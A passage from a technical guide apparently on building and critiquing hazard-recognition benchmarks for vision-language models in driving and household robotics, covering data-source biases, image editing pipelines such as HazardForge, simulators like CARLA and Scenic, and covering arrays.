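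The finished test has 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 still images. The images test whether a robot keeps to its own limits, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The researchers took ideas for these limits from industrial robot standards instead of the injury reports used for the rest of the test.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. On the videos, accuracy was 27 points lower for Claude and 40 points lower for GPT-5, while Gemini's fell less. A written scenario states the important details, such as "had a pill in his mouth", which a model has to detect in a video. But the gap doesn't measure perception alone, because the scenes also differ. Raters saw some risk of injury in 313 of the 319 texts, but a realistic risk in only 94 of the 287 videos. Because most of the videos show no realistic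 risk, a model that always answered "no" would score 67% on the yes/no question about whether there is a risk.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment to intervene were off by 0.75 seconds on average and were within half a second in 56% of the videos. On the still images, the models pointed to objects that the robot was not allowed to handle in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's robotics models beat Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% on text and 10% on video at recognizing risks taken from real injury reports. In July 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu) announced another benchmark for a different skill, supervising a robot safely and asking people when something is unclear. Outside Google, *EMBGuard* (2026), a model that checks robots' plans for danger, also drew on NEISS to identify common household risks.

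An item of this type shows a real kind of harm in a generated image. A child really did get hold of a pill from a relative's pill case, but the incident report doesn't mention where the case stood, how bright the room was or what else lay on the table. The generator has to fill in these details, probably with typical ones, so much of the scene is invented. Because the test set is rebalanced, the number of items on a hazard also doesn't reflect how common it is. The item supports the claim that such accidents happen, but a score on it can't show how well a model would do with a camera in a real living room.

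### What the records leave out

Each source leaves out different incidents. For any hazard, the expected number of records is

encounters × chance of harm × chance that someone records the harm.

Suppose toddlers come within reach of an open pill case 1,000 times. Fifty of these encounters end in poisoning, and 40 of the poisoned children reach an emergency department. Hospitals then have reports of those 40 encounters but no record of the other 960, in which a warning would have been just as useful. A list ranked by injury reports shows which hazards most often end badly, and these may be quite different from the hazards a camera will most often capture.

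Driving logs from a company's fleet have roughly the opposite bias. They mostly contain conflicts that the driver or the software resolved, because crashes are rare and a careful driver avoids many of the situations that lead to them. Every graded scene in WOD-E2E also has at least one acceptable path, so none of them tests a collision that was already unavoidable. That is reasonable for a test of planning, but a high score is no evidence of how a model handles scenes in which the best available choice is to hit something slowly.

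Collections of dashcam videos from the web probably lean towards spectacular crashes, since few people upload a clip in which a ball rolls into the road and nothing else happens. The videos may also already be in a model's training data. Developers also train video generators on accident videos, so generated scenes can have the same bias.

An automatic search adds its own bias because it finds only what its designers told it to look for. Waymo's rules depend on labels from Waymo's own perception software. If that software fails to detect a cable hanging across the road, a rule about debris cannot flag the scene. The search is therefore most likely to miss the scenes that machine vision handles badly, which are the ones a hazard test needs most. Searching with Gemini helps find the cable only if someone thinks to search for cables.

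Builders can add triggers that don't require the software to recognize anything, such as hard braking, swerving or a safety driver taking over. But these still depend on somebody noticing the danger. If a driver passes a hazard without seeing it, the accelerometer records an ordinary drive. The only complete remedy is to have people watch a random sample of the unflagged footage, which would be expensive, as the numbers above show.

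Quality control can remove hazards too. Zeng and colleagues dropped questions that all their models got wrong, reasoning that such questions may be misleading and do not help rank models. Some of them probably were faulty, and others were about details that nobody could see in the video. But this filter would also remove questions about a hazard that every model misses. It would be safer to have people answer the questions and delete only the ones that people also get wrong.

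### Hindsight and the moment of the cut

An annotator who has already watched a crash knows where to look when replaying the clip. A slight movement behind a parked van now seems like an obvious warning, so the annotator may write an answer key that includes something no attentive driver would have noticed in time.

Waymo's labellers watch the whole clip before choosing the critical moment. They are instructed to find the earliest frame in which the event is visible, but also one in which the car has already begun to react, for example by braking. Those may be two different frames. A deer can be in view for a second before the car slows down, and at 80 km/h the car travels 22 metres in that time. The tested models also receive the car's recent speed and acceleration, so if braking has begun, the input reveals part of the answer.

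Hindsight also affects the grades, because raters can play the recording forward and compare each proposed path with what the other road users did next. A path that passes close to a cyclist looks fine if the cyclist stopped. But nobody knew at the critical moment that the cyclist would stop, and the cyclist may have done so only because the real car did.

The trial with people who haven't seen the answer key can correct for much of this, as long as they see the footage only up to the cut. If most of them don't mention the hazard, the builder should move the cut later or change the key.

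Cutting a clip too late causes a different problem. With the same assumptions as for the pallet (1.5 seconds to react, braking at 7 m/s²), a car at 50 km/h needs about 35 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.5 seconds at constant speed. A warning later than 2.5 seconds before impact can reduce the damage but not prevent the collision. If a five-second clip has the impact in the middle, only a warning in the first frame could prevent the crash. Such a clip tests whether a model can describe a crash, but it has to end earlier to test whether the model can warn of one.

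Builders can cut one recording at several points, say five, four and three seconds before impact, to find out when a model first detects the danger. These clips should count as one event in the statistics. Builders need to cut safe recordings the same way, because if every dangerous clip ends just as the car begins to brake and the safe ones end at random, a model can tell them apart by the braking.

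### Permission, privacy and staged scenes

The person who posts a crash video may not have filmed it, and permission to watch a video doesn't cover distributing it in a dataset. Some builders publish only a list of links, but then the test shrinks whenever someone deletes a video, and scores from different years are no longer based on the same videos. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the footage to another company, so the licence has to allow that too.

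Recordings of accidents show people at bad moments, and SHRP 2 filmed drivers' faces and hands. Blurring faces and number plates protects people, but it can hide whether a pedestrian has seen the car. As with editing, the safe scenes need the same blurring as the dangerous ones. Waymo has replaced the names of its cities with letters for confidentiality, so a builder cannot check whether the clips come from places like the one where the model will be used.

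Where no usable recording exists, testers can stage the scene with a dummy, as researchers have done in trials in Wisconsin. The camera image is real, the distance is known to the centimetre, and filming the same spot without the dummy gives a matched safe scene. Staging also avoids injuring people or intruding on their privacy.

A dummy doesn't glance at traffic or hesitate at the kerb, and a model may recognize that it isn't a person. In the test by Choi and colleagues, a resuscitation scene was safe because it involved a mannequin. A model that sees a dummy in the road and answers that no person is in danger is correct about the picture, even though the expected answer is "brake". The builder can avoid this conflict by asking whether the car should brake for an object of that size, or by showing the footage to people first and keeping only the shots in which they mistake the dummy for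 a person.

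## Editing hazards into ordinary photographs

Many hazards have no recordings, and some are too awkward or dangerous to stage. A builder can instead take a photograph of an empty road and have an image model add a deer, so that the road, the light and the camera are real. The hard parts are putting the deer in the right place at the right size without changing anything else, and then working out whether the answer key is still correct.

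### Image, mask and prompt

In masked editing, the image model receives the photograph, a mask that marks the area to redraw, and a text prompt that describes what should appear there. The model fills the marked area with new pixels that fit both the prompt and the surroundings, and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026), a study of attacks on world models, uses the image generator SDXL this way to add vehicles and traffic signs to driving scenes.

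Many editing models also work from a text instruction alone, such as "add a deer on the left side of the road, facing right". The deer's position and distance then depend on how the model interprets the instruction, and sometimes the model draws no deer at all. *Towards Safer Mobile Agents* (Taniguchi, Saito and Hashimoto, 2026) argues that text prompts are especially unreliable for objects that are partly outside the frame or at a chosen distance. In a hazard test, a misplaced object can make the answer key wrong. With a mask, the builder sets the object's position before the model draws anything.

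### How HazardForge places its objects

HazardForge, Taniguchi and colleagues' editing pipeline, starts from 400 photographs. Half are driving scenes from DriveBench, and half come from SA-Bench, a test for guide-dog robots. In every question, the model chooses whether to go left, straight or right, and the correct answer is the direction steered in the original data.

The pipeline keeps that key and puts obstacles in the other directions. It divides the picture into three equal vertical strips, one for each answer. If the key is "go right", the right-hand strip must remain the safest. Of the 13 obstacle types, four count as common (people, motorcycles, bicycles and cones) and nine as unusual (rocks, debris, roadkill, dogs, cats, deer, foxes, pigs and raccoons). The prompt names only the object and the way it faces.

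In the simplest scenes, which Taniguchi and colleagues call static, nearby objects facing the camera occupy both wrong strips. The other three kinds of scene need more work.

For a motion scene, the pipeline uses only photographs whose key is "left" or "right". The mask covers the centre strip, and the object faces away from the correct side. If the key is "right", a deer in the middle faces left, so the safe choice is to pass behind it.

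An intrusion scene shows something entering from outside the frame. Since editors are bad at drawing half an animal, HazardForge draws a whole one and cuts it:

1. The editor extends the picture by *r* pixels on one side, which is known as outpainting.
2. A mask 2*l* pixels wide goes across the old border, and the editor draws the object there.
3. The software crops the extra *r* pixels, and the frame cuts through the object as it would in a real photograph.

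Another object stands nearby in the centre strip unless "go straight" is correct. The paper's formula for the right-hand border works only if *W* is the width of the extended picture. If *W* is the original width, the mask lands *r* pixels too far to the left.

A distance scene has nearby objects in the two wrong strips and a faraway one in the correct strip, to test whether a model knows which of them matter. To place the faraway object, the pipeline finds the vanishing point, where parallel lines such as the edges of a straight road appear to meet. If that point is at height *y′* in a picture of height *H*, the mask consists of the part of the correct strip where

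|*y* − *y′*| ≤ *d* × *H*,

with *d* setting the height of the band. The prompt also tells the editor to make the object smaller.

A second VLM, Qwen3-VL-30B, then checks each edit. It compares the masked area before and after editing, classifies the object as complete, incomplete or missing, and identifies which way it faces. The pipeline keeps the image only if the object is complete and faces the intended way.

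This check catches two common failures, an object that never appeared and one that faces the wrong way. It is less likely to catch a pig the size of a car, because the crop leaves out most of what a viewer would compare it with. Showing the checker the whole picture might not help much. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) reports that models failed to spot objects that did not fit the geometry around them. The researchers created these inconsistencies by erasing an object from one view of a scene and pasting in the same object as photographed from another viewpoint.

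### Reading the MovSafeBench scores

The resulting test set, MovSafeBench, has 7,254 edited images, about 18 for each source image, so images from the same source are not independent tests. Taniguchi and colleagues tested seven open VLMs with 6 to 32 billion parameters on it. Three people also answered 300 questions each, 60 for each kind of scene, with no pictures shared between them.

| Scenes | Images | Average of seven models | People |
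|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 400 | 55.6% | 61.1% |
| Static | 3,093 | 45.1% | 86.1% |
| Motion | 981 | 24.8% | 87.8% |
| Intrusion | 1,999 | 46.4% | 77.8% |
| Distance | 1,181 | 37.3% | 72.8% |
| All edited | 7,254 | 41.4% | not given |

Taniguchi and colleagues conclude that models do worse when an obstacle is present, worse still when it is unusual, and worst when they have to understand motion. Their results could have other explanations. The ones below are inferences from the published numbers and do not appear in the paper.

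People got only 61.1% of the unedited photographs right. The correct answer is the direction the vehicle or robot actually took, and one picture often isn't enough to tell, as with DriveBench's questions about the camera car's next move. After the edit, obstacles block the other two directions, so people can work out the answer and their score rises to 86.1%. The 55.6% and the 41.4% therefore come from two different questions. On the unedited photographs, the models did nearly as well as people, probably because nobody could do much better. It is more useful to compare models with people on the same edited scenes, such as the static ones, where models scored 45.1% and people 86.1%.

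Another problem with the motion scenes is that the correct answer is always "left" or "right", so a model that always answers "go straight" scores zero. LLaVA-NeXT 13B had the highest score of the seven models on the unedited photographs (63.5%) and scored almost as high on the static scenes (62.1%), but got only 2.0% on the motion scenes. This pattern is consistent with answering "go straight" nearly every time, whatever is in the way. Choosing at random among the three answers would score 33%, which is better than the models' average. Choosing at random between left and right would score 50%, and the best model scored 55.8%.

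The 24.8% may therefore reflect a habit of answering "straight" more than how well the models judge motion. Publishing how often each model gave each answer would show whether it does. A better test would use a photograph with room on both sides and show the same deer facing left in one version and right in the other. A model would get credit only for answering both correctly.

The cost of unusual objects is small, 40.4% against 43.4% for common ones. Scores for single objects are hard to interpret because the objects don't appear in the same mix of scenes. Rocks, debris, roadkill and cones never appear in motion or intrusion scenes, while motion scenes make up 30% of the pictures with cats. Suppose every object scored exactly the average for each kind of scene. Cats would then score

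(102 × 45.1 + 103 × 24.8 + 127 × 46.4 + 16 × 37.3) / 348 ≈ 39.2%,

and rocks, by the same calculation, 42.6%. The real figures are 34.8% and 47.8%, so the mix of scenes accounts for roughly 3 of the 13 points between them. It does not explain the gap between common and unusual objects as groups, which the same calculation puts at 41.3% and 41.5%. The paper's text names dogs as the hardest category, but in its table the 34.8% belongs to cats, and dogs score 42.3%.

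The overall figure for people, 77.1%, is also not comparable with the models' 41.4%. It averages all five rows, including the unedited photographs, while the models' figure covers only the four edited kinds. People average 81.1% on those four.

### When the edit changes the correct answer

Taniguchi and colleagues kept the original answer key, which saved them from relabelling thousands of pictures. But with that key, a model can miss the deer completely and still choose the right direction. A test of hazard recognition needs edits that change the correct answer, and after such an edit, any of the photograph's original labels may be out of date.

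In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) inserted hazards into scenes from nuScenes. The recorded driver had often gone straight through the spot where the new hazard stood, so the recorded path was no longer a valid answer. They replaced it with rules that define, for each of their 21 tasks, an area the car must stay out of, a required clearance and a range of acceptable responses. For example, a vehicle blocking the lane may call for stopping, but going around it is also acceptable if there is enough room. The seven planners they tested drove into the forbidden area in 78% to 92% of the edited scenes.

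An edit can accidentally change the correct answer. If the editor puts the deer on the verge instead of in the lane, "brake now" may no longer be right. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026), a system that generates driving data, deals with this by labelling what the editor drew instead of what it was told to draw. It computes the mask from the camera's calibration, the road's geometry and the object's typical size. After the edit, a second VLM finds the object and draws a tight box around it, and the software fits the 3D label to that box. The system rejects edits with impossible geometry or too little change inside the box. Builders of test sets can apply the same principle without the software by writing the answer key only after looking at the finished picture.

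Reviewers should also check how everyone else in the photograph is behaving. The other drivers weren't reacting to a deer when the photograph was taken, so once one is inserted, the car in front may appear to be passing it with its brake lights off. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the deer is farther away than it looks.

### Removing an object or changing one property

Editing can also turn a photograph of a hazard into a safe scene. This doesn't produce new examples of rare hazards, since the builder must already have a photograph of one, but it pairs the real, unedited photograph with a matching safe version.

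Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, removed pedestrians from road scenes to test whether driving models were reacting to them. They located each pedestrian from the dataset's 3D label, used a segmentation model to trace the outline, widened it by 9 pixels and used an inpainting model to fill the gap with background. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all the originals and in 8.5% of the edited pictures. A removal can therefore fail unnoticed, which would make a "no pedestrian" entry in the answer key wrong. To measure how much the inpainting itself affected the models, they also put inpainted patches on empty road. The patches accounted for 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a person.

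Yang and colleagues made a second version of each picture, darkened and tinted to resemble night. The correct path stays the same, so any change in the planned path is a reaction to something irrelevant. On average, darkening and tinting the picture moved every model's path further than removing the pedestrian did.

*What Do They See?* (2026) removes the objects in a road scene one at a time, producing one edited picture for each object. It uses inpainting because a black box or a blurred patch would look strange, and a model might react to that instead of to the missing object.

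For many household hazards, the edit only has to change an object's condition, such as whether a pill case is open or a burner is on. Golovanevsky and colleagues made strawberries blue by changing the hue inside the object's outline and keeping the texture and shading, so the lighting on the fruit still looked the same. This works for colour, but opening a pill case is harder because the editor has to invent the lid and the pills inside.

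Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, measured how well an image editor can make a single change to a scene. They had an image generator create 80 cluttered scenes and then make about 22 edited versions of each, with one difference per version. The 16 types of edit include changes to the colour, number, position and state of objects (open or closed, lit or unlit). They used no masks. The editor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, received the picture and a long instruction to change one thing and leave everything else as it was.

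The edits in CompoSET changed 8% of the pixels on average. Edits to colour or pattern changed 3% to 5%, while edits to a person's pose or action changed more than 20% because the editor redrew a larger area. In earlier tests that paired two separate images, about 97% of the pixels differed. Models that match images to captions often did well on those tests, but all 22 that Delisle and Perona tried on CompoSET scored below chance. When two pictures are unrelated, a model can use any difference to tell them apart. A hazard test that paired a photograph of a deer on one road with a photograph of a different, empty road would have the same weakness.

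About 95% of the variation in the models' success rates was between edits of the same scene. A test with one edit per photograph would therefore give little information about which hazards are hard for a model.

### Light, scale, shadow and contact

A generative editor estimates size, light and shadow from what it has learned about pictures, and it can get any of them wrong. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates each one separately. It places 3D models of 42 people and seven cars in real driving scenes, at points on the recording car's path that the car would reach in 0.5 to 2 seconds.

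The software calculates an object's size in the image from its position in space and the camera's calibration, so a pedestrian twice as far away appears half as tall. It then fits a plane to the laser measurements (LiDAR) of the road around the object and stands the object on that plane, so that feet don't float above the road or sink into it.

The software sets the colour of the light from the sky in the photograph and its strength from the photograph's overall brightness. It renders a soft shadow where the object touches the road, but no direct sunlight or long shadows. In a photograph taken on a sunny afternoon, an inserted pedestrian therefore lacks the long shadow that the real pedestrians have.

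To hide a pedestrian's legs behind a parked car, the software must determine that the car is closer to the camera. It estimates the depth of every pixel and checks the estimate against the LiDAR. The researchers inspected 100 edited views by hand and found no occlusion errors. Finally, the software adds slight blur and noise to match the camera, and confirms that nothing has changed outside the added object and its shadow.

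An ordinary object detector recognized 99.3% of the inserted objects, so the driving models probably didn't overlook them because they were badly drawn, but a model could still treat them as fake. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore took 308 unedited scenes with a real stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the speed reported to the model, so that a collision was imminent. With a second or less to go, none of the paths planned by the three models tested was safe. With two seconds, 23% to 29% were. The failure to brake is therefore not just a reaction to image editing, at least when the obstacle is a car.

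This method needs LiDAR, a calibrated camera and a 3D model of every object, and a phone picture of a kitchen comes with none of these. For road scenes without such data, a ruler helps. On level ground,

height of the object in the picture / distance from its feet to the horizon = real height / height of the camera.

With a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a deer one metre tall should reach two thirds of the way from its hooves to the horizon at any distance. If its back touches the horizon, the editor has made it 1.5 metres tall. The error affects the answer key as well as the realism, because people judge distance partly by size, and an oversized deer looks closer than its hooves indicate.

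The rule also exposes a weakness in HazardForge. In motion scenes, the mask runs from the top of the picture to the bottom, so it fixes the obstacle's direction but not its distance. In distance scenes, the mask extends as far above the vanishing point as below it. Seen from a car, a fox on a level road should be entirely below the vanishing point, so half of the mask is in the wrong place.

### How many edits survive review

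Builders have to plan for rejects. The share that survives depends on what the editor has to do and also on who decides.

| Source | Edit | Share kept | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Adding a hazard to a suitable road scene | 92% | A VLM, with people checking some of the edits |
| Delisle and Perona | One change to a generated scene | 78% | One of the researchers |
| Helbling and colleagues | Removing the offending detail from a photograph | About 22% | An automatic check, then people |

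The 92% pass rate is less impressive than it looks, because most of the selection happened before any editing. Luo and colleagues paired 850 scenes with 21 tasks, and a VLM judged only 3,446 of the 17,850 combinations suitable. For example, a pedestrian can only be added stepping out from behind a parked van if the scene has a parked van. Of the 3,446 edits, 3,181 passed the review, which is 18% of the original combinations.

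People then inspected 168 of the approved edits and rejected five. If that 3% rate holds for the whole set, about 95 of the 3,181 items are faulty, though with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be from 40 to 215. This error rate is tolerable for an average over thousands of scenes, but it is a problem for anyone studying the few scenes that a very good model gets wrong, since faulty items will be overrepresented among them.

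Delisle and Perona rejected 511 of 2,287 edits. Their reviewer checked that the number of objects was right, that nothing else had been added, moved or covered up, that the picture matched its caption, and that the caption made clear which object it referred to. Edits that removed an object had the highest rejection rate, at 41%. A builder needs this kind of edit to turn a hazardous photograph into a safe one, and at that rate would need about 510 attempts to get 300 usable pairs.

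They also had a Gemini model look for unintended changes in 300 of the finished pairs. They checked everything it flagged and confirmed two cases, or 0.67%. The real rate may be higher, because nobody in this audit looked at the pairs the model passed.

Rejecting edits also changes which hazards the test contains. MovSafeBench has 331 static scenes with motorcycles but 27 with bicycles, and 239 distance scenes with cones but 16 with cats. If the pipeline tried every object on all 400 photographs, it kept 83% of the static motorcycle edits and 7% of the bicycle edits. Bicycles are common on roads, so the difference presumably comes from the editor or the checker. A builder who records rejected edits by type can make more attempts at the types with too few accepted edits.

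Some of the rejected images are worth checking again, for the same reason as questions that every model gets wrong. When a checking model detects no generated object, it may have missed one that is hard to see, such as a small, dark deer at the edge of the trees. Comparing the pixels before and after the edit shows whether anything is there.

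## Building hazards in simulators and generative video models

An edited photograph shows a single moment, and the test builder can usually only estimate the distance to a hazard such as a deer. A graphics simulator draws the whole scene, frame by frame, from a list of objects with known positions and speeds. A generative video model produces footage that looks more like a real camera's, but usually without such a list, so the builder must then check what each clip contains.

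### Placing every object

For road scenes, many researchers use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. The builder chooses a map, places the camera car, other road users and obstacles, and sets the weather and the sun's position. CARLA then renders what the camera would capture. For the pallet item, the builder would place a pallet 80 metres ahead and know the exact distance without measuring it.

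The simulator can also output which pixels belong to the pallet, when it comes into view and when the car would hit it. To make the matched safe scene, the builder moves the pallet into the field and renders the scene again with the same light and traffic. Both pictures come from the same renderer, so neither has editing traces that the other lacks.

Nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, so test set builders can also let accidents happen. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) introduces CARLA-Collide, a set of videos of collisions and traffic violations that existing driving systems caused in the CARLA simulator. It also provides real dashcam videos, called Real-Collide, so that a model trained or tested on simulated crashes can also be run on real ones.

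A builder can place an object in a simulator only if someone has made a 3D model of it. Simulated scenes can also look unlike real ones. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) warns that purely synthetic simulators differ from real driving in ways that matter for the systems under test.

The answer key is also exact only about what is in the scene, not about what can be seen in the picture. A pallet on the simulator's list may be hidden behind a van or only three pixels wide. Builders should therefore set a minimum number of visible pixels and have people check the images.

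### Writing a program that samples scenes

Placing objects by hand produces one scene at a time. In procedural generation, the builder instead writes a program that samples scenes. Scenic, an open-source programming language made for this, describes scenes through ranges and constraints. A simplified program for the pallet, with a box standing in for it, could look like this:

```
param weather = Uniform('ClearNoon', 'WetNoon', 'HardRainNoon')
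ego = new Car on road
pallet = new Box ahead of ego by Range(70, 90)
require pallet in road
require (distance to intersection) > 100
```

The first line picks one of three kinds of weather with equal probability. The next two put the camera car ("ego") somewhere on a road and the box 70 to 90 metres ahead of it. If a sampled scene breaks any of the constraints in the "require" lines, Scenic discards it and draws another. Running the program 500 times gives 500 different scenes.

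*David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of language models that write such programs, explains that Scenic also samples whatever the program does not specify, such as a car's model and colour. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, gives ranges for the camera car's target speed and braking force, so one program covers both gentle and hard braking.

Keeping the range between 70 and 90 metres gives every scene the same answer key. At 80 km/h, the driver has less than a second to spare even at 90 metres, so "brake now" is always right. With a range from 70 to 200 metres, the program would need a rule that sets the key from the distance and a constraint that excludes distances where two answers are defensible.

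### Covering every pair of conditions

Ten factors with five levels each, such as weather, time of day, road type and obstacle, give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Rendering them all at one second per scene would take 113 days and produce too many images for people to check.

A covering array is a much shorter list of scenes that contains every pair of levels at least once. For example, each obstacle appears in each kind of weather, and each distance appears at each time of day. The method relies on the assumption that most failures depend on one or two conditions. Ten factors with five levels each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,125 pairs of levels. A single scene covers 45 of these, one for each pair of factors.

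For this example, 45 scenes are enough. Number the levels of each factor from 0 to 4, then build the list in two steps:

1. For each of the 25 combinations of two numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to 4, give factors 1 to 5 the levels *a*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b* and *a* + 4*b*, keeping only the remainder after division by 5. Give factors 6 to 10 the same five levels in the same order.
2. For each of the 20 ordered pairs of different levels *x* and *y*, set factors 1 to 5 to *x* and factors 6 to 10 to *y*.

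The 25 scenes from step 1 cover every pair of levels except those in which a factor and its copy (1 and 6, 2 and 7, and so on) have different levels. Step 2 adds the missing ones. By comparison, 45 random scenes would miss about

1,125 × (24/25)⁴⁵ ≈ 179 pairs,

and it would take about 170 random scenes to bring the expected number of missing pairs down to one.

*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a possible next stage, in which software draws exact values from the range each level represents, often using real-world probabilities, then groups similar scenes and keeps the centre of each group. That last step is risky for a hazard test because the centre of a group is its most typical scene.

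The 45 scenes in the example cover every pair of levels but at most 5,400 of the 15,000 combinations of three, so they may not reveal that a model misses a deer only at dusk, in rain and behind a hedge. Covering every combination of three takes at least 125 scenes. Each level of each factor appears in only nine of the 45 scenes, which is enough to notice that a model always fails in fog but too few to measure its failure rate there. Scenes with impossible pairs, such as hard rain and a dry road, have to be replaced, which can increase the total number of scenes.

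### Results from simulated scenes

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested two older open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, on scenes from Scenic and CARLA. Its program samples a scene graph, which is a list of objects and the relations between them, such as "camera car, barrier ahead, hard rain". Scenic and CARLA turn the graph into a picture, and the same graph supplies the answer key. If the graph contains a barrier, the correct answer to "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?" is "yes".

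The researchers drew 200 scenes for each combination of question and weather. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the models' accuracy.

| Question | Model | Clear, noon | Hard rain, noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it necessary to stop? | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
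| Does a building block the route? | LLaVA | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Qwen2-VL's accuracy on right turns fell from 83.2% in clear weather to 6.0% in rain. The turn was clear in every scene, so the model's mistake was to advise against a safe manoeuvre, although Chaudhary and colleagues call this a critical safety risk. Both models were more accurate in rain when deciding whether to stop. Rain may make them more cautious, which would improve their answers in front of a barrier but not at a clear turn, where caution leads to errors. Blocking the turn in half the scenes could have shown whether the change in accuracy came from caution or perception.

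LLaVA's result on stopping in clear weather is more worrying for a hazard test. In one scene with a barrier in plain view, it answered that the road was clear and there was no need to stop.

The confidence intervals apply to the scenes the program can produce. The program for stopping in rain chooses only between a barrier and an empty road, so the result can't be generalised to everything a driver might meet in the rain.

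Sorokin and Friedl (2026) rendered the inside of a car in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*. Their program varies the driver's build, clothing and expression, along with the seat belt, a baby seat, luggage, small objects and the light. The listed values give about 8.7 million combinations, not counting the angle of the suitcase. Constraints remove impossible combinations, such as a suitcase and a child in the same place.

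GPT-5-Chat made at least one mistake on 71.7% of randomly sampled scenes, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 38.2%. Two BMW prototypes failed on 37.2% and 30.0% of them. These rates look high partly because each scene has twelve scored features and one mistake counts as a failure. With a pass mark of 90% of the points instead of 100%, the rates fall to 18.7% for GPT-5-Chat and 4.2% for Gemini.

GPT-5-Chat's most common mistake was to describe a happy driver as serious. The program creates the smile by adjusting a 3D model of a face, so the answer key records the setting correctly, but people may not recognize the expression. A test builder should ask a few people how the driver looks before counting this as a failure of perception. The rendering seems adequate for most of the other features, since one prototype gave matching results for 89% of the features when the researchers re-created 53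 scenes in a real car.

A builder can generate household hazards by matching objects with places. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a different test from HomeSafe-Bench, does this in the household simulator VirtualHome. Annotators marked 136 locations where an object could become dangerous, such as the top of a refrigerator or the area around a stove, and labelled 367 objects as flammable, electrical, unsafe for children and so on. A program then put matching objects in these places, such as paper beside the stove, and produced 3,042 candidate hazards.

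A VLM then looked at ten views of each candidate and kept the 580 (19%) it judged clearly visible and convincing. A rule can therefore place a hazard correctly and still produce a scene that doesn't look dangerous. A reviewer checked 116 of the accepted hazards and found no errors, but didn't check the rejected ones. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that a similar filter may have removed valid but difficult pictures from its synthetic laboratory scenes.

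Yao and colleagues combined the accepted hazards into 1,000 tasks, each with one to five hazards in a room that the model has to explore. The best model reached an F1 score of 34.7%, while a person scored 98.0% on 50 of the tasks. F1 combines the share of reported hazards that were real with the share of real hazards that were reported. Most of the hazards the models reported were real, but they missed most of the hazards in the rooms, especially objects that could fall and things dangerous to children. Yao and colleagues attribute this to poor recognition of risk, though a model can also miss a hazard because it never looked in that direction.

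The test's 3,000 hazards make it look more varied than it is. They come from at most 580 different cases, so each case appears at least five times on average, and all the tasks take place in just four rooms.

The laboratory study separates recognizing a hazard from knowing what is dangerous. Each picture comes with a scene graph, and models did well when given the graph as text but struggled with the picture alone. ASIMOV-2.0 showed a similar gap between text and video, but its texts and videos covered different scenes. In the laboratory study, the graph and the picture represent the same scene, so poor perception is a more likely explanation for the gap.

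### Road users that follow instructions

Ranges and constraints work well for positions but less well for unusual behaviour, such as a person getting out of a car to pick something up from the road. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to control people and vehicles. For each one, the model receives a written role and, every two seconds, a description of the surroundings. The simulator turns the model's decisions into physically possible movements. The resulting benchmark, SemanticPlan, has more than 50 types of situation in over 230 scenes based on real drives.

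It tests planning software instead of VLMs, and the best planner in its collision track had an overall score of 0.651 out of 1. The reliability of the simulated people is more relevant to test builders. On ten types of situation that software could check automatically, they did what their role required 88.9% of the time, so the intended event didn't happen in about one run in nine. They also walked at 2.04 metres per second on average, compared with 0.97 in the real recordings.

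The simulator logs what happens in each run, so a program can find and remove failed runs. Running the language model live is slow. In one comparison, three simulations of the track with live road users took 15.1 hours, while the track that replayed stored movements took 1.5 hours. Replay also gives every model under test the same scene, but the other road users cannot react to the model.

### What world models add and lose

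Making rendered scenes look real without changing their content is difficult. Sorokin and Friedl tried using image generators to make their rendered car interiors more realistic, but the generators sometimes moved the driver's arms or changed the camera's viewpoint. Because these changes could make a correct answer key wrong, they left the generators out of their pipeline.

A driving world model learns from camera footage of recorded drives how scenes continue, and generates the next few seconds as video. The builder typically supplies a starting frame and a path for the camera car, and sometimes boxes that mark where other road users should be. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a system that takes the car's path, a detailed map and 3D boxes and generates matching video for seven cameras. A builder could take a recording in which a van waits at a junction and move the van's box into the car's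 lane. The street, lighting and camera characteristics would still resemble the recording, without anyone having to model the street in 3D.

The box is only an instruction, though. A simulator can report where the van is, but a world model outputs only pixels. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, surveyed 163 papers that present world models and found that only six let users look up the state of objects or physical properties while the model was running. They explain that these models sample from visual patterns in their training data rather than calculating motion from physical laws. Objects can therefore appear or vanish for no reason.

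### Crashes that don't happen

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the usual driving datasets contain almost no collisions, so a world model trained on them learns how dangerous situations unfold almost entirely from those that ended safely.

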